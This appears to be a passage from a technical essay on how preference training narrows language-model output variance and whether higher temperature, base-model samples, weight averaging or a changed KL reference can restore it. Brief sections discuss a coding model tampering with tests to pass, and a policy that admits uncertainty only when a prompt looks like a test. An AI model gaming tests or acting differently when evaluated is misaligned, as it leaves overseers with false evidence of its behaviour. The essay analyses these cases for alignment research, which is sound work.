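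PPO, which learns from the model's own samples, barely changed the stance in either direction. Too little variance does not seem to fully explain this, because PPO also failed to increase the supportive stance, which the model already sampled often. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the result to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

Outside examples help only if they contain the missing behaviour. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they disagreed widely about which values a chatbot's answers should reflect. The English answers of 21 language models were much more uniform. When a model produced four candidate answers in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values in an average of only 15% of cases.

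The researchers then tried to train two Llama models towards each of four value positions, with an AI judge picking the preferred answers. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as expected by chance, even with candidates from all 21 models. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, coverage of traditional values rose to 60% and the fine-tuned models' win rates rose to roughly 70–90%. These win rates may be inflated because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, but that can't easily explain the difference between datasets, since all of them used the same judge.

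More data from more models may therefore not be enough to capture minority views. Someone has to ask the models for variety, although in this case a general request worked without naming the missing values.

### Policies that differ only outside training

Training on rewards or demonstrations can fail to separate policies that behave the same on every training prompt. Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of two policies, one that always admits uncertainty and one that does so only when a question looks like a test. If every training prompt looks like a test, both policies admit uncertainty every time during training.

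Both policies earn the same reward, so developers cannot use it to tell them apart, however many samples they draw. If other policies in the mixture earn less, the ordinary gradient still favours the more common of the two, as it does with equally good answers. Training can therefore favour one policy over the other for a reason unrelated to honesty.

In the experiment with Alice and Bob, training on A questions made the model refuse every B question. Barzdukas and colleagues had built the model's mixture of policies by fine-tuning it on 1,500 transcripts, which gave both personas' replies to 375 multiple-choice questions under each label. When they supplied the opening words "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", the model answered or refused as that persona should. Reinforcement learning on A questions also led to refusal of B questions in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters,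 and in a version where A and B were two different sets of questions instead of two labels.

A further round of reinforcement learning on B questions, which the researchers did not run, would presumably have started with groups of refusals that all scored zero. The reward in this experiment also differed between the personas, because Bob refused A questions. Two larger experiments come closer to the hidden case.

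In one experiment, the model learned twenty policies, each of which answered questions under three of six labels and refused the rest. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the others. If training had covered only A and D, four policies would have earned the same reward, so the reward could not have determined which other questions the model would answer.

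The other experiment labelled questions with years from 2024 to 2027. Each of three policies answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones.

| Stage | Most common policy | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the mixture | 2024 cutoff | 78% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions | 2025 cutoff | 81% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on 2026 questions | 2026 cutoff | 96% | 0% |

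The policies with 2025 and 2026 cutoffs did equally well on 2025 questions, so the first round of reinforcement learning could not distinguish them. The 2025 policy, which had been three times as common in the fine-tuning data, became dominant. The second round succeeded because the 2026 policy was still in the mixture. No policy answered 2027 questions, and neither round produced one that did.

These experiments show that selection can work this way, but not how often it does. The researchers planted the policies, marked the prompts with obvious labels and mostly used a model with 1 billion parameters. They also found it hard to remove all these simplifications at once. Developers can turn a hidden difference between policies into selectable variance by including prompts on which the policies would behave differently. With dispositions, however, they may not know which prompts those are.

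### Prompting for the opposing view

If a model's ordinary answers no longer vary, developers might still prompt it for the missing view and train on the results. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether this remains possible after one-sided training. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable options from opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individual choice versus obligations to a group.

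For each of six dimensions, the researchers trained models towards one end and, in separate runs, towards the other. They kept 1,536 questions for testing. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

They distinguished a model's default choice from its steerability, the share of questions on which it followed instructions to answer from either side. They also measured recognition, the share on which it could identify the option that matched each side. They then fine-tuned the fully trained Llama models further on recognition questions alone. The table shows averages over the twelve Llama runs.

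| | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default choice on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Models with a uniform default did not always lose steerability. DPO made GPT-4.1 mini's default almost completely one-sided at every penalty strength the researchers tried. Steerability stayed above 80% with $\beta=2$ but fell below 25% with $\beta=0.05$.

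The RLHF runs also simulated disagreement between raters. With the weakest penalty, the default was about as one-sided for a 75/25 majority (93%) as for unanimous raters (92%). For a 55/45 majority, it was 70%.

The multiple-choice results exaggerate how much the model had lost. When the researchers removed the options and asked Llama to argue for the opposing side, a judge rated its answers on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested view. The average rating fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after. A developer could therefore still have collected some usable answers from models that almost never chose the opposing option.

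The recovery after recognition tuning suggests that training had made the opposing view hard to elicit without erasing it. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between similar tasks. Recognition and steerability also moved in opposite directions in a separate test on political survey questions, where one-sided fine-tuning raised recognition from 13% to 33% but lowered steerability from 46% to 31%. Each configuration had only one training run.

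When a steering prompt succeeds, developers can use the resulting answers as fine-tuning examples, much as Zhang and colleagues created their training data by asking for diverse answers. However, the prompt adds no variance to the model's ordinary answers. A failed prompt is harder to interpret, because another prompt or a little tuning might bring the view back. Neither result shows how quickly further training would change the model's default answers, since Dierking and colleagues did not retrain the one-sided models towards the opposing view.

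### Training one preference after another

A direct test would train a model until nearly all its samples showed one disposition, then reward the opposite disposition in its own samples. It would compare the speed and final result of this second stage with those of a model that had skipped the first. The closest experiments do only part of this.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives in sequence, in both orders, for each of four datasets. They measured the share of held-out pairs on which training had shifted the model towards the preferred answer, relative to the original model. A score of 50% means no overall shift. For each objective, the table shows the score when it was trained first, and the scores before and after training when it was trained second.

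| Objective | After training, when first | Before training, when second | After training, when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (the other objective was helpfulness) | 67.0% | 41.1% | 59.7% |
| Helpfulness (the other was harmlessness) | 66.1% | 38.1% | 57.8% |
| Coherence (the other was verbosity) | 66.0% | 51.2% | 59.8% |
| Honesty (the other was instruction following) | 82.4% | 84.3% | 86.0% |

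Harmlessness and helpfulness (from the HH-RLHF dataset) each ended 7 to 8 points lower when trained second than when trained first. But they also started lower, and they gained slightly more during training. Training on the earlier objective had lowered the model's starting score on the later one without slowing its learning.

When coherence was trained second, its score rose about half as much as when it was trained first, but the average strength of the preference rose slightly more. Honesty did better when trained second, because training on instruction following had already improved it.

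These results support the reply more than they test the original argument. DPO's training data supplies both answers in each pair, so the method doesn't depend on what the model samples. Bhandari and colleagues also did not measure output diversity. Their objectives were different but not opposed, with training gradients nearly at right angles in all eight sequences.

Some of the RLHF runs on CDEval rewarded answers that went against the model's existing tendency. With $\beta=0.1$, Llama still favoured its original side after training on four of the six dimensions, whichever side the reward favoured. On one of these four, attitudes to authority, it switched sides only when $\beta$ was 0.02 or less.

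A lack of samples cannot explain this resistance, because the researchers calculated the expected reward over both options exactly. The KL penalty explains at least part of it. One reward model typically scored the two options only 0.08 apart, so at $\beta=0.1$ even the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the rewarded option by just 2.2.

The experiments therefore show that a second preference can end up weaker than if it had been trained alone, but not that low diversity makes it slower to learn. They leave open how well on-policy training would work if earlier preference training had made an opposing disposition almost universal.

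### When low variance protects a good disposition

Low variance makes a bad disposition hard to correct, but it can also protect a good one when later rewards are flawed, as they often are. For example, a coding model may be able to pass tests by tampering with them. If it does so in 10% of attempts, 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain both honest and dishonest ones, and a reward for passing will quickly favour tampering. If it tampers once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups will be mixed, and its honesty may survive a training run of fixed length.

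The protection lasts only while the bad behaviour stays rare. If one attempt in 1,000 involves tampering, eight attempts at each of 105,000 prompts would include about 840 cases. When one attempt in a group of eight succeeds by tampering and the other seven fail, GRPO gives the tampering an advantage of about +2.65. Developers may therefore have time to notice and repair a flawed reward, but they can't rely on the model to stay honest indefinitely if training on that reward continues.

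The experiments offer little direct evidence of this protection. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, Bhandari and colleagues found that a strong preference for harmless answers survived later training for helpfulness, with scores of 95.6% before and 95.9% after. However, training for helpfulness alone had also improved harmlessness on this dataset, so the two objectives probably did not conflict. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the model's preference weakened most on the pairs where it had been strongest.

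Low variance also doesn't protect a model against bad demonstrations, because the model can learn from them without having to sample them itself. In the CDEval experiments, supervised fine-tuning reversed existing defaults within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. A model that is uniformly honest on familiar prompts may also be dishonest on new ones, and a flawed reward could select for that dishonesty as soon as training included those prompts.

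Developers would ideally keep little variance in dispositions they are sure about and more in those they may want to revise. A single KL penalty cannot make that distinction, because it applies to every kind of answer. Dierking and colleagues propose an additional penalty that applies only to chosen topics and keeps the mix of views near a target. If ordinary RLHF would give view $s$ with probability $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)$ and the target is $q(s)$, the optimum is

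$$p(s)\propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the added penalty. Suppose there are two views, RLHF would leave one at 1%, and the target is 50%. With $\alpha=0.5$, that view would appear in about 9% of answers, and the share of mixed groups of eight would rise from 8% to 53%. In a preliminary trial with two pairs of dimensions, the method increased the reward on one dimension while moving the mix of views on the other closer to its target. The researchers have not yet tested whether the preserved variety makes later retraining easier.

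## Whether temperature or base-model samples restore the variance

A penalty that protects variety has to be in place before the model narrows. If a model has already narrowed, developers can raise the sampling temperature or add answers from the base model, which they usually still have. Raising the temperature only adjusts the probabilities that remain in the narrowed model. The base model still produces answers in their original proportions, but it also has its original faults.

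### What a higher temperature changes

If temperature $T$ acts on whole answers, it changes the policy to

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)^{1/T}}$$

The log-odds between any two answers then shrink by a factor of $T$:

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_T(y')}=\frac1T\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}$$

At temperature $T=2$, odds of 100 to 1 between two answers become 10 to 1. The answers keep the same order of probability at every temperature, and the calculation uses only the model's existing probabilities, so a rare good answer and an equally rare bad one become more common by the same factor.

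In the worked example, sampling at $T=2$ gives the same distribution as doubling the weight on entropy during training. Flagging rises from 0.43% to about 6% of answers, and few poor answers return. On these figures, raising the temperature seems to recover the lost variance with almost no loss of quality.

But the example has only four kinds of answer, whereas a real model can also produce a huge number of meaningless strings. Suppose there are a million of these, each with a probability of $10^{-10}$. At $T=1$ they make up 0.01% of samples. At $T=2$ each has a weight of $10^{-5}$ before rescaling, so their total weight is 10, compared with about 1.06 for all the sensible answers.

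| Temperature | Flagging, without junk strings | Flagging, with junk strings | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43% | 0.43% | 0.01% |
| 1.3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 17% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 0.6% | 90% |

With junk included, the flagging rate peaks at about 2.2% near $T=1.55$, where a quarter of the samples are junk. By $T=2$, the rate has fallen almost to its starting level.

Junk can also make selectable variance look greater than it is. A judge gives junk a low score, so a group containing some junk has unequal rewards and produces a training signal. That signal mostly trains the model to avoid junk, which it already did at $T=1$.

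Real samplers flatten the probabilities one token at a time, so errors accumulate with length. Suppose that at each position one token makes sense and 100,000 others do not, each with a probability of one in a billion. At $T=1$, 98% of 200-token answers contain no senseless token. That share falls to 53% at $T=1.2$ and to less than one in 100 million at $T=1.5$. Many samplers therefore discard the least likely tokens, but this can remove the token that would have begun the missing kind of answer.

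If the narrowing is uneven, a single temperature also can't correct it precisely. According to *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026), training on correctness rewards reduces entropy most at the tokens where an answer could branch, while other positions stay varied for longer. A temperature high enough to restore variety at those tokens may add too much randomness everywhere else.

### Coverage rises, then falls

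Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) measure this trade-off using precision and recall in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under a reference distribution, such as human text. Recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model covers. Random text raises entropy but not recall.

Their theorem limits both measures. If $P$ is the reference distribution, $V$ the size of the vocabulary, $L$ the length of the text and $Z$ the largest gap between any two of the model's logits, then

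$$\text{precision}\le\frac{|\mathrm{Supp}(P)|}{V^L}\,e^{ZL/T}$$

Here $|\mathrm{Supp}(P)|$ is the number of acceptable texts, and $V^L$ is the number of possible texts. Recall has the same limit, apart from a constant that sets the weight given to missing text. As the temperature rises, the exponential term falls towards 1, so the limit approaches the share of possible texts that are acceptable, which is close to zero for long texts.

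The theorem shows that very high temperatures must fail, but it constrains moderate ones little. If 0.1% of tokens are acceptable at each position and the largest logit gap is 20, the upper bound on precision stays above 100%, and so rules nothing out, until $T$ reaches about 2.9.

Verine and colleagues analyse moderate temperatures using an artificial model with two faults. At one position it gives some acceptable tokens too little probability, and at another it gives a little probability to unacceptable ones. Raising the temperature reduces the first fault but worsens the second, so recall can rise at first but eventually falls below its value at $T=1$.

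Their experiments broadly agree. In a task where small models wrote multiplication problems, recall rose with temperature and then dropped to zero. They also tested instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models on 165 competitive programming problems, at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. They measured precision as pass@1 and recall as the gap between pass@100 and pass@1. As temperature rose, recall improved little or not at all before declining, and the results for story writing were similar.

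Verine and colleagues conclude that temperature works well only for models already trained for broad coverage. For a small Olmo model trained on stories, one of their alternative training losses raised recall from 8.9% to 12.6% at almost the same precision. Preference training usually narrows coverage, so raising the temperature may help least in the models that most lack variety.

### Matching the entropy of the data

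Adjusting the temperature can produce the right amount of variety but the wrong kind. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared open models' continuations of short pieces of text with the continuations in their training data. Even without preference training, the models' continuations were less varied than those in the data. For OLMo, an early model in the Olmo family, the effective number of distinct continuations was 297, against 339 in the data.

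A temperature of about 1.9 raised OLMo's entropy to that of the data, but 7% of the probability then fell outside the estimated range of the real continuations. The generated text was also less predictable under a separate language model, with an average negative log-likelihood of 4.94, compared with 4.68 for the real continuations. These continuations were only a few tokens long, so the same temperature would probably do more damage to a full answer, where more errors can accumulate.

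Wu and Farnia instead propose generating several continuations and giving more weight to the unusual ones. This left only about 2% of the probability outside the real range. They also count its lower negative log-likelihood, 3.71 against 4.94 for temperature, as an advantage. But real text scored 4.68, so temperature came closer, and the reweighted text was more predictable than real text.

In one test, the researchers asked a model a thousand times for a vibrant city in northern America. Reweighting the answers reduced Toronto's share from 20.6% to 17.7% and raised Miami's from 1.8% to 4.6%. The method can promote only answers that appear in the sample.

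### Raising the temperature during reinforcement learning

Later training needs varied samples only while it runs, so developers could raise the temperature for training and lower it for users. In most work on checkable rewards, the training temperature is 1, according to *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026). At any other temperature, the samples come from $\pi_T$ while the update applies to $\pi$, so the training is no longer on-policy, as *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains.

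The standard correction multiplies each sample's contribution by an importance weight, $\pi(y)/\pi_T(y)$. With a fixed baseline $\bar r$ for the reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\left(r(y)-\bar r\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(r(y)-\bar r\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary update at $T=1$. An exact correction therefore removes the extra push towards rare answers from the higher temperature. The samples may give a better estimate of the update, but its average is as small as before.

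The correction can also make the estimate much worse, because an answer's weight is a product over all its tokens. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens at each position, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. At $T=1.2$ it samples them 86% and 14% of the time. After 1,000 tokens, a typical answer has a weight of about 0.0007, although the average weight is 1. A few answers with very large weights bring the average up to 1, and most batches will contain none of them. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes the same problem when developers sample and train with different software, which gives slightly different probabilities. Developers usually cap the weights, which makes the updates less noisy but biased.

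Alternatively, developers can apply the temperature to the policy being trained as well, as *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) does. The samples then match the policy that training improves. However, training can cancel the temperature by making the logits larger. If every logit doubles, sampling at $T=2$ gives the same distribution as the original model at $T=1$.

This may explain a result in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3 models to write code and measured diversity as the share of distinct four-token sequences across eight samples. Diversity converged to similar values regardless of the training temperature, but temperature still affected whether training succeeded. At 0.6, the model could start below that final level of diversity, and diversity then kept falling until training failed. Qwen3 trained stably even at 1.8, and the best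 schedule raised the temperature from low to high in stages.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, also found that temperature alone did not stop GRPO from narrowing a model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily at every temperature they tried. When they trained on correct and incorrect answers separately, correct answers sampled at a high temperature raised entropy, while incorrect ones lowered it even faster than ordinary GRPO did.

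The difference makes sense because high-temperature samples include more answers that the model rarely gives. Ordinary GRPO rewards the correct ones, which moves probability towards rare answers, but it also penalises the incorrect ones, which moves probability back to the common answers.

Wang and colleagues therefore added correct answers, less than 2% of all samples, from a separate set. They sampled this set at temperatures up to 1.2 when entropy was too low and down to 0.8 when it was too high. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

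| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with added correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.6 | 51.6 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.2 | 47.7 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 67.8 | 69.7 |

The method also beat both GRPO and the starting model at pass@1024 on two mathematics competitions, so the gain did not come only from making common solutions more frequent. Performance was highest at an intermediate level of entropy.

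*Let it Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the temperature within each answer. The temperature starts at 1.2, so that samples differ in their general approach, and falls as the answer continues, so that the details stay coherent. By the hundredth training step, it stays above 1 for roughly the first 100 tokens. In mathematics training, this gave higher pass@16 than fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 or 1.2 for two Qwen models and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The advantage shrank when each group had sixteen answers. The method also needed capped importance weights to keep the worst of sixteen answers improving.

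These results show that temperature can help reinforcement learning, especially when a checkable reward separates useful rare answers from errors. But the models could already solve some of the training problems, and none of the experiments started with a model that preference training had pushed away from the behaviour the new reward favoured.

### Adding samples from the base model

The base model can supply information that no longer appears in the narrowed model's samples. In the worked example, a fifth of the base model's good answers flag uncertainty. If developers take 20% of their samples from the base model, the share of all answers that flag uncertainty rises from 0.43% to about 7%, and 46% of groups of eight become mixed. But half of the base model's answers are poor, so the share of good answers falls from nearly 100% to about 90%.

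The recovery is smaller than it looks because most of the base model's answers that flag uncertainty are poor. Only 2.3% of the combined samples are good answers that flag uncertainty. About 17% of groups of eight would contain at least one such answer, compared with 3% before. If the new reward counted only flagging, about two thirds of the answers it reinforced would be poor. The reward must therefore cover quality as well, even though the earlier preference training had already dealt with it.

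Plant breeders face this choice when they consider crossing an improved variety with unimproved stock. The cross brings back lost variants but lowers the average. Labroo and colleagues note that crossing separate populations can also break up combinations of genes that worked well together.

Breeders compare possible crosses with the usefulness criterion, which predicts the average after selection among a cross's offspring:

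$$U=\mu+i\,h^2\sigma_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the offspring before selection, $\sigma_P$ is their phenotypic standard deviation, and $h^2$ is heritability. The selection intensity $i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the selected plants' average exceeds $\mu$. The formula adds the response predicted by the breeder's equation, with $S=i\sigma_P$, to $\mu$.

In an invented example, a cross between two improved varieties has an average yield of 100 and a standard deviation of 4, while a cross with unimproved stock has an average yield of 90 and a standard deviation of 12. Heritability is 0.5 in both.

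| Share of offspring selected | Intensity | Usefulness, improved cross | Usefulness, unimproved cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 5% | 2.06 | 104.1 | 102.4 |
| Best 1% | 2.67 | 105.3 | 106.0 |

The unimproved stock is worth using only if the breeder selects strongly enough to make up for the lower average. Low heritability would also favour the improved cross, because selection would turn less of the extra variance into progress. A noisy judge has a similar effect when selecting among a language model's outputs.

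The criterion assumes that the variation is roughly symmetrical, but this is often untrue of base-model answers. Suppose the new reward is 1 for a good answer that flags uncertainty, 0.8 for a good confident answer and 0 for a poor one. Drawing 20% of the samples from the base model lowers the average reward from 0.80 to 0.72 and raises its standard deviation from 0.013 to 0.24. Most of the new spread comes from poor answers, so the expected best reward in a group of eight rises only from 0.807 to 0.835. A developer who looked only at the variance would greatly overestimate the benefit.

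### Why these samples are hard to learn from

When the base model writes some of the answers in a GRPO group, the training is off-policy, and the mismatch with the trained policy is usually larger than when sampling at a higher temperature. If each token of a 500-token answer is on average half as likely under the trained policy as under the base model, the correct importance weight is about $10^{-150}$, so the answer has practically no effect on the update.

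Developers can ignore the correction and treat the base model's answer as if the trained policy had produced it. PPO and GRPO still limit each update, usually by no longer rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value. If each round of sampling can raise a token's probability by only about 20%, it takes about 34 rounds to go from 0.1% to 50%. With a limit of 1.3, it would take about 24 rounds.

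Without the correction, the update also optimizes a different objective. It raises the probability of whichever rewarded answers the base model produces, which is close to imitation. Developers may want that, but supervised fine-tuning does it more directly.

The base model is a convenient source of answers for this purpose. In the example, one in ten of its answers is good and flags uncertainty, compared with about one in 232 from the preference-trained model. Collecting 1,000 such answers would take about 10,000 samples from the base model or 232,000 from the trained model. Developers could then fine-tune on these answers, or use DPO on pairs in which they are preferred to equally good confident answers, although DPO may again amplify a small preference.

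Base models often ignore instructions or continue a prompt instead of answering it, so real collections would need more filtering than this calculation suggests. The trained model could rewrite the base model's drafts to fix these faults. But if that model strongly tends toward confident prose, it might also remove the expressions of uncertainty, so developers would need to check that the edited drafts still contain them.

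These methods require a judge that can recognise the missing behaviour. Developers can add random base-model samples without naming that behaviour in advance, but later training will keep it only if the new reward favours it. Prompting for several different answers, as in verbalized sampling, could provide samples for the same kind of selection without the base model's formatting errors.

### Averaging with an earlier checkpoint

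Developers can also bring back part of an earlier model by averaging its weights with those of the current one. Dang and colleagues tested this on models that had become less varied during supervised fine-tuning. If $w_0$ and $w_t$ are the weights of an early and a late checkpoint, the combined model has the weights

$$w=\delta w_0+(1-\delta)w_t$$

They mostly used $\delta=0.5$ and took the early checkpoint from the first pass through the fine-tuning data, rather than using the base model itself.

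The main experiments fine-tuned two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten passes through 30,000 mathematics solutions. As fine-tuning continued, pass@1 rose but pass@k soon began to fall. The averaged models had higher pass@k than the early checkpoint and equal or higher pass@1 than the late one. Averaging also improved Gemma's score on MATH-500 by 5 to 7 percent when the final answer was either the most common of many answers or the one selected by a reward model.

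A higher temperature also raised pass@k, but at no stage of fine-tuning did it reach the level of the final averaged model. Dang and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on pass@k. If $\rho$ is the success rate on one problem and $\bar\rho$ is the average over all problems, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k]\le1-\left((1-\bar\rho)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)\right)^{k/2}$$

Pass@k is lower if average accuracy is low, or if the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails the others. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy but pushed the success rates on individual problems towards 0 and 1. Sampling at $T=1.5$ made these rates less extreme but lowered average accuracy. Weight averaging also made them less extreme, and it raised average accuracy.

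The variance in this formula is between problems, and it has a simple relationship to selectable variance within them:

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]=\bar\rho(1-\bar\rho)-\mathrm{Var}(\rho)$$

At a given average accuracy, reducing the variance between problems raises the average selectable variance by the same amount, so the averaged model should be a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

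Dang and colleagues tested this with GRPO on new mathematics problems. Training from the averaged model reached higher pass@1 with less data than training from the final fine-tuned checkpoint, which improved slowly. They also trained from an early checkpoint with the highest pass@4, which learned better than the final checkpoint but did worse than the averaged model. Returning to an earlier checkpoint thus recovered useful variation but discarded skills that later fine-tuning had taught.

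A simple calculation suggests why averaging can work better than raising the temperature. In a table of logits, averaging the base model with the preference-trained model undoes half of the change in log-odds from preference training. In the worked example, flagging rises from 0.43% to 3.2%, and 23% of groups of eight are mixed, while more than 99.9% of answers remain good. A junk string that was equally unlikely in both models stays about as rare. Raising the temperature doesn't use the base model, so it also weakens what the model learned in pretraining about avoiding junk. Averaging the weights of neural networks is not the same as averaging their logits, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

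The experiments averaged only checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, and the later training had the same goal of solving mathematics problems. One test started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and fine-tuned it further on supervised data. Averaging improved both pass@1 and pass@k on competition problems, but the earlier checkpoint in the average came from that same fine-tuning, not from before preference training. The experiments are therefore good evidence that averaging helps later reinforcement learning after overlong supervised fine-tuning, but only indirect evidence that it helps after preference training. Averaging could also weaken behaviors that developers wanted to keep, such as refusing dangerous requests.

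### Changing the reference policy

Developers can also change the reference policy, which the KL penalty pulls the model toward during later training. Resetting the reference to the current policy lets a long training run move further from its starting point. It does not restore lost variety, because the penalty then keeps the model close to the narrowed distribution.

Using the base model as the reference would favour its wider distribution instead. In the worked example, good confident answers outnumber good answers that flag uncertainty by 231 to 1 after preference training, but only by 4 to 1 in the base model. For the optimal policy to flag uncertainty in half of its good answers, the new reward must favour flagging by $\beta\log231\approx5.4\beta$ if the reference is the preference-trained model and by $\beta\log4\approx1.4\beta$ if it is the base model, so a much milder reward is enough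 with the base model.

Changing the reference does not change the first batch of samples, though. If all eight answers in a group are the same confident answer, they still receive the same reward and penalty. The base reference would also pull the model back towards poor answers unless the new reward still penalised them. A different reference therefore works best with a method that first gets the model to produce the missing answers.

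| Method | What it restores | Main cost | Evidence of benefit to later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Rare answers that are still much likelier than junk | More errors, and samples that may not match the trained policy | Gains in mathematics when Wang and colleagues kept only correct extra samples, or Yang and colleagues lowered the temperature within each answer |
| Base-model samples in reinforcement learning | The base model's range, in the samples only | Lower average quality, with very small or biased updates | Calculation only |
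| Base-model answers as demonstrations or preference pairs | The answers that developers select | Filtering, and knowing which behaviour is missing | Indirect: fine-tuning and DPO can teach rare behaviour from answers written by other models |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | That checkpoint's full range | Loss of everything learned since | Better than an over-trained checkpoint in mathematics, but worse than averaging |
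| Weight averaging | Part of the earlier checkpoint's range | May undo wanted training | Faster learning and higher pass@1 in mathematics, from supervised checkpoints |
| Base model as the KL reference | A wider target, but no new samples at first | A pull towards the base model's faults | Calculation only |
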